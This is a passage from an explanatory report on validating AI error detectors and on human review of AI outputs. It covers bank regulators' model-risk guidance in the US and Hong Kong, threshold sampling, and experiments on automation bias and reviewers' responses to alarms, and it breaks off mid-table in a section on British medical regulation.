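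Many banks will buy their detectors, and the supplier may keep the code and training data secret. The agencies still expect the bank or an outside party to validate the detector, and they advise banks to learn about its design, development data and performance. Banks can test these products with planted errors too, but the results won't easily show whether the detector runs on the same language model as the system it checks, so the bank should ask the supplier. The agencies are also revising their separate guidance on outside suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, the draft would let banks match their scrutiny of each supplier to its risk, and it wouldn't be enforceable either.

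The supplier's answer matters because of what the agencies call aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on one another or share assumptions, data or methods. This is the closest the guidance comes to the problem of shared errors. If a bank's summarizer and its checker both read the same faulty extract from a company's accounts, they could each pass validation and still approve a wrong figure. The agencies recommend an inventory of models detailed enough to show such combined risks. For detectors, it would help to list the underlying language model and the source documents, so that readers could see whether the checker shares them with the primary model.

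The agencies also warn in the guidance that a sound model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and they advise further analysis before extending a model beyond its original purpose. For example, a bank might validate a detector as a diagnostic aid while analysts read every summary, and later let the analysts skip summaries the detector hasn't flagged. The earlier validation would not have tested the detector for use as a safeguard.

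### The gap for generative AI

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the new guidance in April, said that the three agencies would "in the near future" request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not seem to have done so by early December. The FDIC has asked for comments on its examinations of banks' information technology. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that this request mentions agentic AI, but the request is about technology and cyber risks, not model validation. Meanwhile, the agencies have been questioning banks directly. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from October, describes questions about the limits on AI agents and whether people still take part in key decisions.

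On November 4 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its own examiners. It covers "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI, and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific supervisory framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework creates no new requirements and does not extend to banks that only the Federal Reserve or the FDIC supervises.

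The framework addresses several weaknesses of language-model checkers, though it isn't specifically about them. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, the OCC recognizes that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that give varying outputs, change frequently or depend on another company's model. All three may well be true of a language model that judges summaries. The OCC encourages tests for hallucinations and for inconsistent responses to similar prompts. A bank could apply the second test to a checker by submitting the same faulty summary many times, with small changes in wording, and counting how often the checker fails to flag it.

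Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour shifts with updates, prompts or a supplier's modifications. The OCC therefore suggests that banks consider whether their suppliers must give notice of material changes. Such notice would help with the problem Doula and Mühlhäuser found, where changing a model's settings was enough to break a statistical guarantee.

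The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four risk tiers. The lowest covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers uses that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances. A checker that gives an analyst a second opinion would therefore need lighter controls than the same checker releasing letters to customers by itself. This resembles the distinction between a diagnostic aid and a safeguard.

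The OCC distinguishes between a human who approves each output before the bank uses it and one who monitors an independently running system and can intervene. Either way, the reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what the system does, and clicking a button to approve it may not count as review. An analyst who has ten seconds for each unflagged summary lacks that capacity.

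Mayer Brown points to another passage, which says that banks may treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If a bank approved a detector as an aid and its analysts stopped reading unflagged summaries, the bank could record a failure before anyone had found a missed error. This rule is sensible because, when errors are rare, a bank might take a long time to discover the first one.

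The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to work out many concerns about AI themselves. For error detectors, at least, they can reasonably start with independent challenge, comparison with real outcomes and attention to shared data. All three are possible with a language model, and a bank can adopt them without waiting for the agencies to extend the guidance.

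### Hong Kong's sandbox

In 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the territory's banks, launched a sandbox, a controlled setting in which banks could try out generative AI with technical help and feedback from the supervisor. The first group had ten banks with 15 projects. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* describes what they learned.

Most of the banks' measures against hallucination aimed to prevent errors in the primary model. HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) calls this an "Anti-Hallucination Curriculum", in which the model gets source documents to rely on, instructions to cite them, and further training to correct recurring errors. One bank also reduced the randomness of its chatbot's answers. This makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which doesn't help if that answer is wrong.

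Some measures did check the output. In one, the model checked its first answer against the source before giving a final one. In another, it had to state its confidence so that the bank could send low-confidence answers to a person. Both rely on the primary model to detect its own mistakes, and a model that misreads a document once may misread it again. The HKMA's report describes careful prompting as "a mitigation, not a guarantee" and says that banks saw a need for further safeguards in high-stakes work.

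The clearest example of human review comes from a bank that used a language model to check its customers. The model classified search results for a customer's name, such as a news story about a fraud, as "relevant", "irrelevant" or "not sure", depending on whether they concerned that customer. At first its "not sure" labels had low precision because the bank had too few ambiguous examples to train it on. The bank then added an uncertainty threshold, sent cases the model flagged as ambiguous to compliance experts, and used their decisions to improve the model.

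The serious mistake would be a confident "irrelevant" about a story that did concern the customer. If the experts see only the cases the model marked as uncertain, no one will see that mistake, and feedback from the experts' decisions won't correct it.

The HKMA then made "A.I. vs. A.I." a theme of the second group, which had 27 projects from 20 banks. HKMA (2025) gives automated quality checks on AI-generated outputs as an example and says they improve accuracy and consistency at scale. The HKMA published that statement when it announced the projects, before the trials began.

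### Results for the application and results for the checker

To show that a checker works, a bank would have to report how many known errors it caught and how many sound outputs it flagged. The figures that the HKMA and the press have published for the two groups mostly measure something else:

| Published result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Suspicious-transaction reports took 30% to 80% less time to prepare | Speed of the application |
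| Users rated 86% of outputs favourably | Users' opinion of the application |
| Reports scored above 0.86 for similarity to experts' reports | Wording of the application's output |
| A judge model preferred a bank's latest model to the previous version in about 70% of cases | The application, according to a judge |
| A language model read all case narratives instead of a sample | Coverage, not accuracy |
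| A risk-analysis agent cut query times by 95% "with full accuracy" | Speed and accuracy of the application |
| Wealth-management chatbots scored above 99 out of 100 | Accuracy and relevance of the application |
| A bank's system detected manipulated selfies with over 96% accuracy | A detector of fraud |
| None of about 20 deepfakes got past another bank's controls | A detector of fraud |

The first five results come from the HKMA's report on the first group. The next two come from The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and the last two from Biometric Update's *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*. None of the nine results measures how well a program finds another AI system's errors.

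A high similarity score does not show that a report is accurate. The bank trained a model on 1,000 sample narratives and then compared its reports with experts' reports using BLEU and ROUGE, which score the overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 1. Scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86. But if a 500-word report gives a transfer as HK$15,000 instead of HK$1,500, the score hardly changes because only one word is different, even though that word would matter more to an investigator than most of the others.

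The result is reliable only if the judge model was accurate, which the HKMA's report doesn't establish. The bank was training a small model to find investment opportunities in financial news. A large language model wrote the reasoning that the small model learned from, and a large language model also judged the small model's results on 500 articles. If these were the same model or closely related ones, the judge could have marked the small model as correct when it repeated the large model's mistakes. The bank could have tested both the judge and the small model by having experts mark a sample of the same articles.

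The two deepfake results do concern detectors, but those detectors look for outsiders trying to deceive the bank. Twenty attempts are also too few to rule out a fairly high miss rate. If one selfie in 1,000 were fake, only about 2% of the other system's flags would be correct, even with 96% accuracy on both real and fake selfies. Biometric Update notes that limited public detail on testing makes the systems hard to compare.

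### The October 2026 guidance

On October 15, 2026, the HKMA replaced its 2019 high-level principles on AI with new supervisory guidance. The Standard reports that the guidance groups nine principles under accountability, resilience and trust. The accountability principles require clear ownership and human oversight throughout a system's life. The resilience principles require systems to be secure and fail safely, and the trust principles cover fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy. The HKMA also published a report on resilience that day, with good practices for "AI vs AI", according to HK01's *金管局推動銀行業負責任應用AI 將就代理式治理監管框架作諮詢*.

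For an error detector, failing safely would mean that an output doesn't count as checked when the detector crashes or can't find the source document. A program that shows either a flag or nothing doesn't fail safely, because a reviewer sees the same blank result when the detector is broken as when it finds no errors. Clear ownership would mean that a named person is responsible for the outputs the detector passes as well as those it flags.

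HKMA (2024) repeats consumer-protection principles from 2019 that hold a bank's board and senior management accountable for all AI-driven decisions, with "no black-box excuse". A bank that sent a customer a letter with the wrong interest rate could hardly defend itself by saying that a second AI system had approved it.

The HKMA is now extending the idea to AI agents. In a further round of 36 projects, banks and other financial firms will study how AI can oversee other AI systems in real time. The Standard lists customer onboarding, payments and insurance claims among the processes. A missed error is more serious in these settings, since an agent may already have made the payment by the time a person reads about it. In November the HKMA also released a discussion paper on responsibility for AI agents, as reported in The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026).

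The American agencies describe in some detail how to test a model, but they exclude language models from that advice. The HKMA has had banks try language models as checkers, but it has not published comparable evidence of how many errors those models miss. A Hong Kong bank could use the American methods to produce that evidence.

### Sampling on both sides of a threshold

Banks already have a way to look for cases that their money-laundering controls miss. Monitoring software searches customers' transactions for suspicious patterns, such as a series of cash deposits just below a reporting limit, and raises an alert when a score or an amount passes a threshold. HKMA (2026) says that a growing number of Hong Kong banks are adopting or exploring a more holistic approach to this monitoring. The software looks for crime by customers rather than errors by an AI system, but a bank has the same difficulty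 finding what it missed, because investigators normally read only the alerts.

To test a threshold, the bank reruns the software on past transactions with a lower threshold and collects the additional alerts. Investigators review a random sample of these and a sample of cases just above the real threshold, preferably without knowing which is which. If many of the cases below the real threshold are suspicious, the bank should lower the threshold. If hardly any of those just above it are, the bank can raise it to save investigators' time. Banks call this above-the-line and below-the-line testing.

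The method carries over directly to an error detector that produces a score. In this invented example, a detector has scored 10,000 summaries from 0 to 100 and flagged those at 70 or above. People review all the flagged summaries and a sample of the others:

| Score | Summaries | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 (flagged) | 150 | 150 | 90 | 90 |
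| 70–79 (flagged) | 250 | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| 60–69 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 0–59 | 9,200 | 400 | 4 | 92 |

The two middle rows show whether the threshold is in the right place. Errors appear in 10% of the summaries just above it and 4% of those just below it. By Elkan's rule, the first group is worth flagging if a miss does at least nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and the second if it does at least 24 times as much. A threshold of 70 therefore suits a bank that judges a miss to be between nine and 24 times as harmful as a false alarm.

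The bottom row shows why sampling near the threshold is not enough. If the bank reviewed only the flagged summaries and those just below the threshold, it would estimate that the detector had caught 115 of 131 errors, a sensitivity of 88%. Including the low-scoring summaries lowers the estimate to 115 of 223, or 52%. Most of the missed errors are in this low-scoring group because it is very large, even though errors are rare in it.

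Real detectors make this kind of mistake. Semantic entropy, for example, gives its lowest scores to errors that a model repeats consistently. A bank should therefore also take a random sample from all the unflagged outputs. The sample should be large, because four errors in 400 summaries, as in the example, would be consistent with about 25 to 235 errors in the whole group.

Some detectors give only a yes or no, so a bank cannot sample outputs that scored just below the threshold for flagging. It can sometimes create a score by running a language-model judge several times on each output and counting the verdicts, as CARE does. If a fixed-rule checker always gives the same verdict on the same output, the bank has to sample the unflagged outputs at random.

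Error detectors are easier to test than money-laundering alerts in one respect. An analyst can usually settle whether a revenue figure is right by checking the company's accounts, but a bank may never learn whether a transaction its investigator found suspicious involved a crime. This advantage largely disappears for claims in words, because Li and Liu's annotators often disagreed about what counted as an error.

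The Hong Kong bank with the "not sure" category could use the same approach. Besides the ambiguous cases, it could send its compliance experts some stories that the model had narrowly classified as "irrelevant" and a random sample of those the model had rejected with complete confidence. The first sample would help the bank set the threshold for uncertainty, and the second would help it estimate how many relevant stories about its customers the model had dismissed.

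## How people respond to warnings and to their absence

A bank can estimate how many errors its detector misses by sampling unflagged outputs. How many of those errors do harm depends on the people who read the outputs, who may read differently because they have a detector. Psychologists have long studied this with simple alarms. A few recent experiments have tested people with an AI system that checks statements, diagnoses or images for errors. Other experiments have given people wrong AI advice without any detector.

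### False alarms also weaken trust in silence

In Meyer's analysis, false alarms should weaken only compliance, the response to flags, and misses should weaken only reliance, the tendency to relax when there is no flag. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 test trials.

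One group had no alarm. Of the other three, one had an alarm that was always right, one had an alarm that went off on 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students acted on correct alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
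| Students acted on false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Students accepted correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Students accepted silence during a failure | – | – | – | 5% |
| Detection score (higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The alarm's misses affected students as Meyer's theory predicts. They acted on every correct alarm but kept watching the gauge when the alarm was silent, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Their vigilance also led them to report a failure in 18% of the trials that had none.

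The false alarms affected both responses. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. Yet during silence they followed the target worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still checking the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. The groups had only eight students each, and a session of 80 trials is too short to measure alarm fatigue, the gradual loss of response that may follow months of mostly false alarms.

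Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found a similar asymmetry when the aid made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students had two seconds to decide whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3. Before each grid, they saw either a red cue, which predicted a 3, or a green cue, which predicted no 3. The students responded to red cues in much the same way whether 75% or 95% of the green cues were right. But when only 75% of the red cues were right, they stopped relying on the green ones, even though 90% of the green cues were right.

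The students would have scored better by obeying the cues, so adding a person made this system less accurate. The images were blurred and shown only briefly, and a reader with the source document at hand should do better. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) later reported the same asymmetry in participants' behavior but not in their subjective estimates. A hospital that surveys its staff about their trust in a detector may therefore learn little about how they act when it gives no warning.

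*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) describes a fault-detection task in which an AI system sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time. Together, the two mistakes hurt people's performance more than the sum of their separate effects. A citation checker could make the same pair of mistakes by flagging a real case and missing an invented one in the same paragraph. Müller also cites an experiment in which misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally when both were easy to see.

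Users of an error detector may be less wary when it gives no warning than these students were. In both experiments, half of the trials contained a fault or a target, and the students learned after each trial whether they had been right. In a bank or hospital, most outputs are correct, and a reader who misses an error may never find out.

### A fact-checker that did not help its readers

The largest of the recent experiments tested an AI system's verdicts on news. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half of them false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact check, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to open ChatGPT's, and some saw one written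 by people. People wrote the headlines, but readers faced the same problem as a user of an error detector.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, and 82% of the headlines it labelled false were false. This is good performance for a detector, but it did not help readers. DeVerna and colleagues measured the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Compulsory ChatGPT checks lowered this difference by 4.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while human fact checks raised it by 18.1 points.

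ChatGPT's mistakes in checking headlines misled people. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.8 points. Belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points, although two headlines are weak evidence for a general rule. Belief in the other 18 false headlines, which it correctly called false, did not fall significantly.

The human and ChatGPT fact-checks differed in more than their source. Nearly all of the benefit from the human checks came from greater belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of the true headlines. The study also used ChatGPT 3.5, which is far behind current models, and a better model would presumably be unsure less often.

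The "unsure" result matters for any detector with a middle category. The Stanford brain-scan monitor, for example, puts about three-fifths of missed bleeds in its "similar confidence" group. If radiologists took that label as mild reassurance, as these readers seem to have taken "unsure", showing it could be worse than showing nothing.

Participants who could choose whether to open a ChatGPT check opened one for just over half of the headlines. They were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had opened a check that correctly called it false. This doesn't show that the checks caused the belief, because people may have opened checks on headlines they already found plausible. Even so, people who consult a detector may not accept its verdict.

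### A traffic light for doctors

An experiment with doctors had a better result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six written patient cases. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

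Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. According to Qazi and colleagues, physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

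This is the experiment closest to the use of an error detector in a hospital, and its results support the detector as a diagnostic aid. But one group of physicians saw both cues together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traffic light. The average gain also doesn't show what physicians do when the light is green and the recommendation is wrong, which can happen because even three models from different families can share an error. Half of the recommendations in the experiment were wrong, so the warnings were more likely to be right than they would be in ordinary work.

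### General and tailored warnings

The easiest warning to provide is a permanent notice that the AI system can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 medical students. In each of three ambiguous cases, students chose between two diagnoses and then read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the one they had not chosen. They changed their answer 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

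The students gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments of this type, so there was little excess trust for the notice to correct. The result is also imprecise, since the confidence interval is wide enough that the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice in particular.

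A tailored warning names the problem in a specific answer. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) compared the two kinds in an 18-question history quiz. Some of the AI answers were correct, some had subtle errors, and some had errors meant to be obvious.

| Share of questions answered correctly | No warning | General notice | Tailored warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer correct | 100% | 97% | 100% |
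| Subtle error | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Obvious error | 56% | 69% | 81% |

The pilot had only 18 participants. The percentages fit six people per group, each answering six questions of each kind, so 81% would be 29 of 36 answers and 69% would be 25. A difference of four answers among 12 people is too small to establish that tailored warnings work better. The general notice also did much better here than in the trial with medical students, possibly by chance or because the task was different.

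Zhu and colleagues based each tailored warning on a known problem in the answer. A real detector would sometimes miss an error or warn about a correct answer, and the pilot doesn't show how people would react to these mistakes. One participant complained, "The warning messages confuse me. I just want the correct answer."

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the wider evidence in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and find that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. They describe an experiment in which Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people logic and estimation problems with a language model's advice. A disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. A warning that makes readers doubt everything equally has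 the same weakness as a detector with too many false alarms.

### When doctors receive wrong AI advice

Other experiments test how doctors respond to the primary model alone. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult error-free recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

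The group whose AI advice contained errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. This happened even though using ChatGPT was voluntary. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

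Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a rating suggested by a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

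Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, had 38 doctors examine a mannequin, read the charts and choose doses of two drugs for six patients with sepsis. The doctors then saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, two of them unsafe, and said whether they would stop each one if a machine were about to carry it out. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are included.

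These conditions favored the doctors. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the doctors had already chosen their own doses. They also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the doctors behaved the same way, they would stop about 35 safe ones for each unsafe one. However, doctors who saw fewer unsafe recommendations might well stop fewer safe ones.

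*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows wrong AI advice, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. For example, a doctor makes a commission error by accepting an AI's wrong diagnosis and an omission error by overlooking a mistake because the detector didn't flag it.

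The advice experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much a detector's silence changes people's behavior. They do show that doctors often accept a primary model's wrong answers even without a second program that appears to approve them. When a detector misses an error, the reader still has such an answer on the screen. The exact acceptance rates don't carry over to other settings, because the researchers made a third to a half of the recommendations wrong in the trials with written cases and in the simulated ward, and nearly a third of the later suggestions wrong in the mammography experiment.

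### Can a reviewer make up for a detector's misses?

Students who watched a gauge caught 95% of the failures that their alarm missed, but they knew the alarm would miss most failures. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models*, tested a detector that was usually right. They asked 276 people to look at screenshots of video games and find defects such as missing textures or objects that passed through walls. In some conditions, participants also saw defect reports from GPT-4o, design documents for the game with explanations of possible defects, or both.

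| Accuracy | No help | Documents only | Detector only | Detector and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 41.3% | 43.8% | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| Detector missed the defect | 34.8% | 27.4% | 24.6% | 35.7% |
| Detector raised a false alarm | 27.3% | 21.5% | 26.3% | 21.8% |

The detector helped a great deal overall, but when it missed a defect, people who saw its report did worse than people without help. The lack of a warning seems to have made them less likely to find the defect themselves. When they were given the documents as well as the report, their accuracy returned to about the level of people without help.

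The second row should be read with some caution because it is probably based on few screenshots, given that the detector was right about 97% of the time in controlled tests. The conditions also appear to have used different screenshots, and some may have been harder than others. Without such a difference in difficulty, it is hard to explain why documents alone were associated with lower accuracy on the missed defects.

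A reviewer first has to know what the detector can't find. An analyst who uses Li and Liu's checker of financial figures, for example, should know that it may miss every invented amount when the source contains no amounts. Blanchard and colleagues cite work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which people detected more AI errors after reading descriptions of where the system tended to fail. But a written explanation may not be enough. In Müller's experiments, participants rated an AI system that looked for people near railway tracks. The participants had learned that the system couldn't judge danger, yet people's position relative to the tracks affected the ratings more than any other factor.

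Reviewers also need time. The game testers spent about nine seconds on each screenshot, while the intensive-care study allowed about seven minutes per patient. The tasks differed, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of time, but nine seconds would not be enough to check a clinical summary against its source. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify. The protocol for the trial with 44 physicians, *Trust or Verify?*, lists time pressure and fatigue among the conditions that can worsen automation bias. Tests with unhurried volunteers may therefore overestimate what a reviewer will catch at the end of a long shift.

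Finally, the reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the detector. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers, another saw three web search results beside each answer, and a third ran a search themselves.

| Average rating | Answers only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
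| Correct answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people more skeptical of false answers without reducing their belief in correct ones. When people searched for themselves, they also became more confident in the correct answers. This is better than general doubt, but the improvement was modest. People still rated minor hallucinations above 3 out of 5 on average, even though about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer. They also rated the AI system less favorably after seeing the search results, so a supplier may have little incentive to show them.

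People do not always look at the evidence available to them. In the intensive-care study, eye-tracking data from 19 doctors showed 37% more glances at the AI screen when a recommendation was unsafe. The doctors did not look back more often at the patient's chart or monitor, or at the AI's explanation. Most of them rejected the unsafe doses anyway, perhaps because they already knew what dose they wanted.

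Under these conditions, a reviewer can catch some of the errors a detector misses, but an organization shouldn't assume the reviewer will perform as well as before. It needs to measure how many unflagged errors its reviewers find with the detector switched on.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

One way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to ask for it first. For example, a radiologist would record a diagnosis before seeing the detector's signal, and could then revise it. The intensive-care doctors in Festor and colleagues' study worked in this order, which may have helped them recognize extreme doses. The study had no group that saw the recommendation first, so it can't show how much the order helped. The doctors still changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation.

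Blanchard and colleagues also cite a study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos of "cognitive forcing", interface steps that make people think before they accept a suggestion. These steps reduced overreliance on incorrect AI suggestions in decisions about nutrition. But the experiment with 400 people suggests that extra friction can make users reject good and bad advice alike.

Judging first also takes as long as working without the detector. This approach suits a diagnostic aid but removes most of the time savings that lead organizations to want a safeguard. A hospital could require it for a random sample of cases and compare the first judgements with the final ones. That would show how often the detector led doctors to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a right answer.

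### Giving the reason for a flag

An explanation can help a reader check a verdict, or make a wrong verdict more convincing. The game-testing experiment shows both effects. When GPT-4o described a screenshot correctly but drew the wrong conclusion about the defect, people with its report were 51.7% accurate, compared with 37.0% without help. When both the description and the conclusion were wrong, people with the report were 9.8% accurate, compared with 30.6% without help.

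The medical evidence is similarly divided. In a trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Seeing the model's reasoning helped them identify and correct its errors. The results may differ because radiologists were better able than students to spot a faulty step.

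The useful part of an explanation is probably what the reader can check. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. A flag on a clinical summary should therefore show the sentence in the record that conflicts with the summary. Seeing the recorded dose gives a doctor much more to work with than reading "This dose appears inconsistent with the patient's history." Similarly, a flag on a citation should open the decision.

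Explaining why a detector flagged an output does not help people catch the errors it missed. Explaining why an output passed could even increase their reliance on the detector, since when the detector misses an error, its explanation would give them a reason to accept it.

### Planting known errors

An organization can also put known errors among the unflagged outputs and see whether reviewers find them. Airport security does this with software that adds images of weapons to scans of ordinary bags. This is meant to give reviewers a reason to keep looking and to tell them when they have missed something.

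Experiments with simple alarms indirectly support the use of planted errors. Students who expected an alarm to miss some problems kept checking when it was silent. Wiczorek and colleagues also cite a study by Gérard and Manzey in which a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance weakened only after a larger drop in precision. A small number of planted errors might therefore be enough to keep people reading. These studies don't show whether the effect would last for months, or whether reviewers would learn to recognize the planted errors.

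Planting errors is easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose a company plants 20 errors in 900 unflagged transcripts that already contain 20 real ones, and its reviewers find 12 of the planted errors. The best estimate is that they also find 12 of the real ones and miss eight. This estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, so the company should copy them from mistakes its detector has missed. It also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the transcripts.

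Records of how people work can also show how carefully they check a model's output. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Liu, Zhou and others in which 77 people used a language model that the researchers had set up to give some false information. People who relied on it heavily tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading, while more careful users moved through the text in small steps. A bank could similarly record whether analysts open the source before approving an unflagged summary. If nobody had opened the source, the bank would know that nobody had checked the summary against it, even if the summary later turned out to be correct.

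## Oversight rules in medicine and in European law

Reviewers often overlook errors that a detector has not flagged, so a rule that only requires a final human check may do little good. Medical regulators and the European Union still rely heavily on such checks. Neither seems to have written rules specifically for error detectors, so users have to work out how the general rules apply.

### Britain's workshop on hallucinations

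The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Britain. Through its AI Airlock programme, it examines real AI products with their developers to find where existing rules fall short. In February 2025 it held an online workshop on hallucinations with clinicians, researchers, companies, the National Health Service and NICE, the body that writes England's clinical guidelines. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* sets out the participants' recommendations, which are not formal policy. It describes a discussion and one product's test results, but no simulation in which clinicians searched for planted errors.

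Some participants proposed sorting uses of language models into three zones. In "no-go areas", where an error could do severe harm, a model should never work without human oversight. In "caution zones", which include clinical notes and summaries, people should supervise it closely. "Safe zones" include administrative work, patient engagement and help with research. Under this scheme, clinicians could use a summary checker such as CARE to direct their attention, but not to decide which summaries to leave unread.

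Patient engagement is an odd choice for a safe zone. The participants noted that risk depends partly on how well users can detect hallucinations, and a patient is less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong dose.

The group recommended combining automated checks with human verification to find hallucinations, because even experienced reviewers miss errors and reviewing takes a lot of effort. It also wanted manufacturers to track model versions and define an acceptable hallucination rate, which regulators could set before approval and monitor afterwards. Clinicians would learn how to report errors through the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's system for reporting problems with medicines and devices. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers software.

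The workshop's participants therefore treated automated checks as a diagnostic aid. They wanted numerical measures to support clinical judgement, and had less confidence in risk management where a product reduces or removes the human role. They did not propose a figure for the acceptable rate of hallucinations or settle who would count them. If a detector does the counting, the rate leaves out any it misses, so a manufacturer with a poor detector could appear to meet the limit.

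The product in the case study, AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, answers clinicians' questions from NICE guidance and declines to answer if it can't find the information. Reviewers checked all its answers by hand, along with those of GPT-4o:

| | SmartGuideline | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
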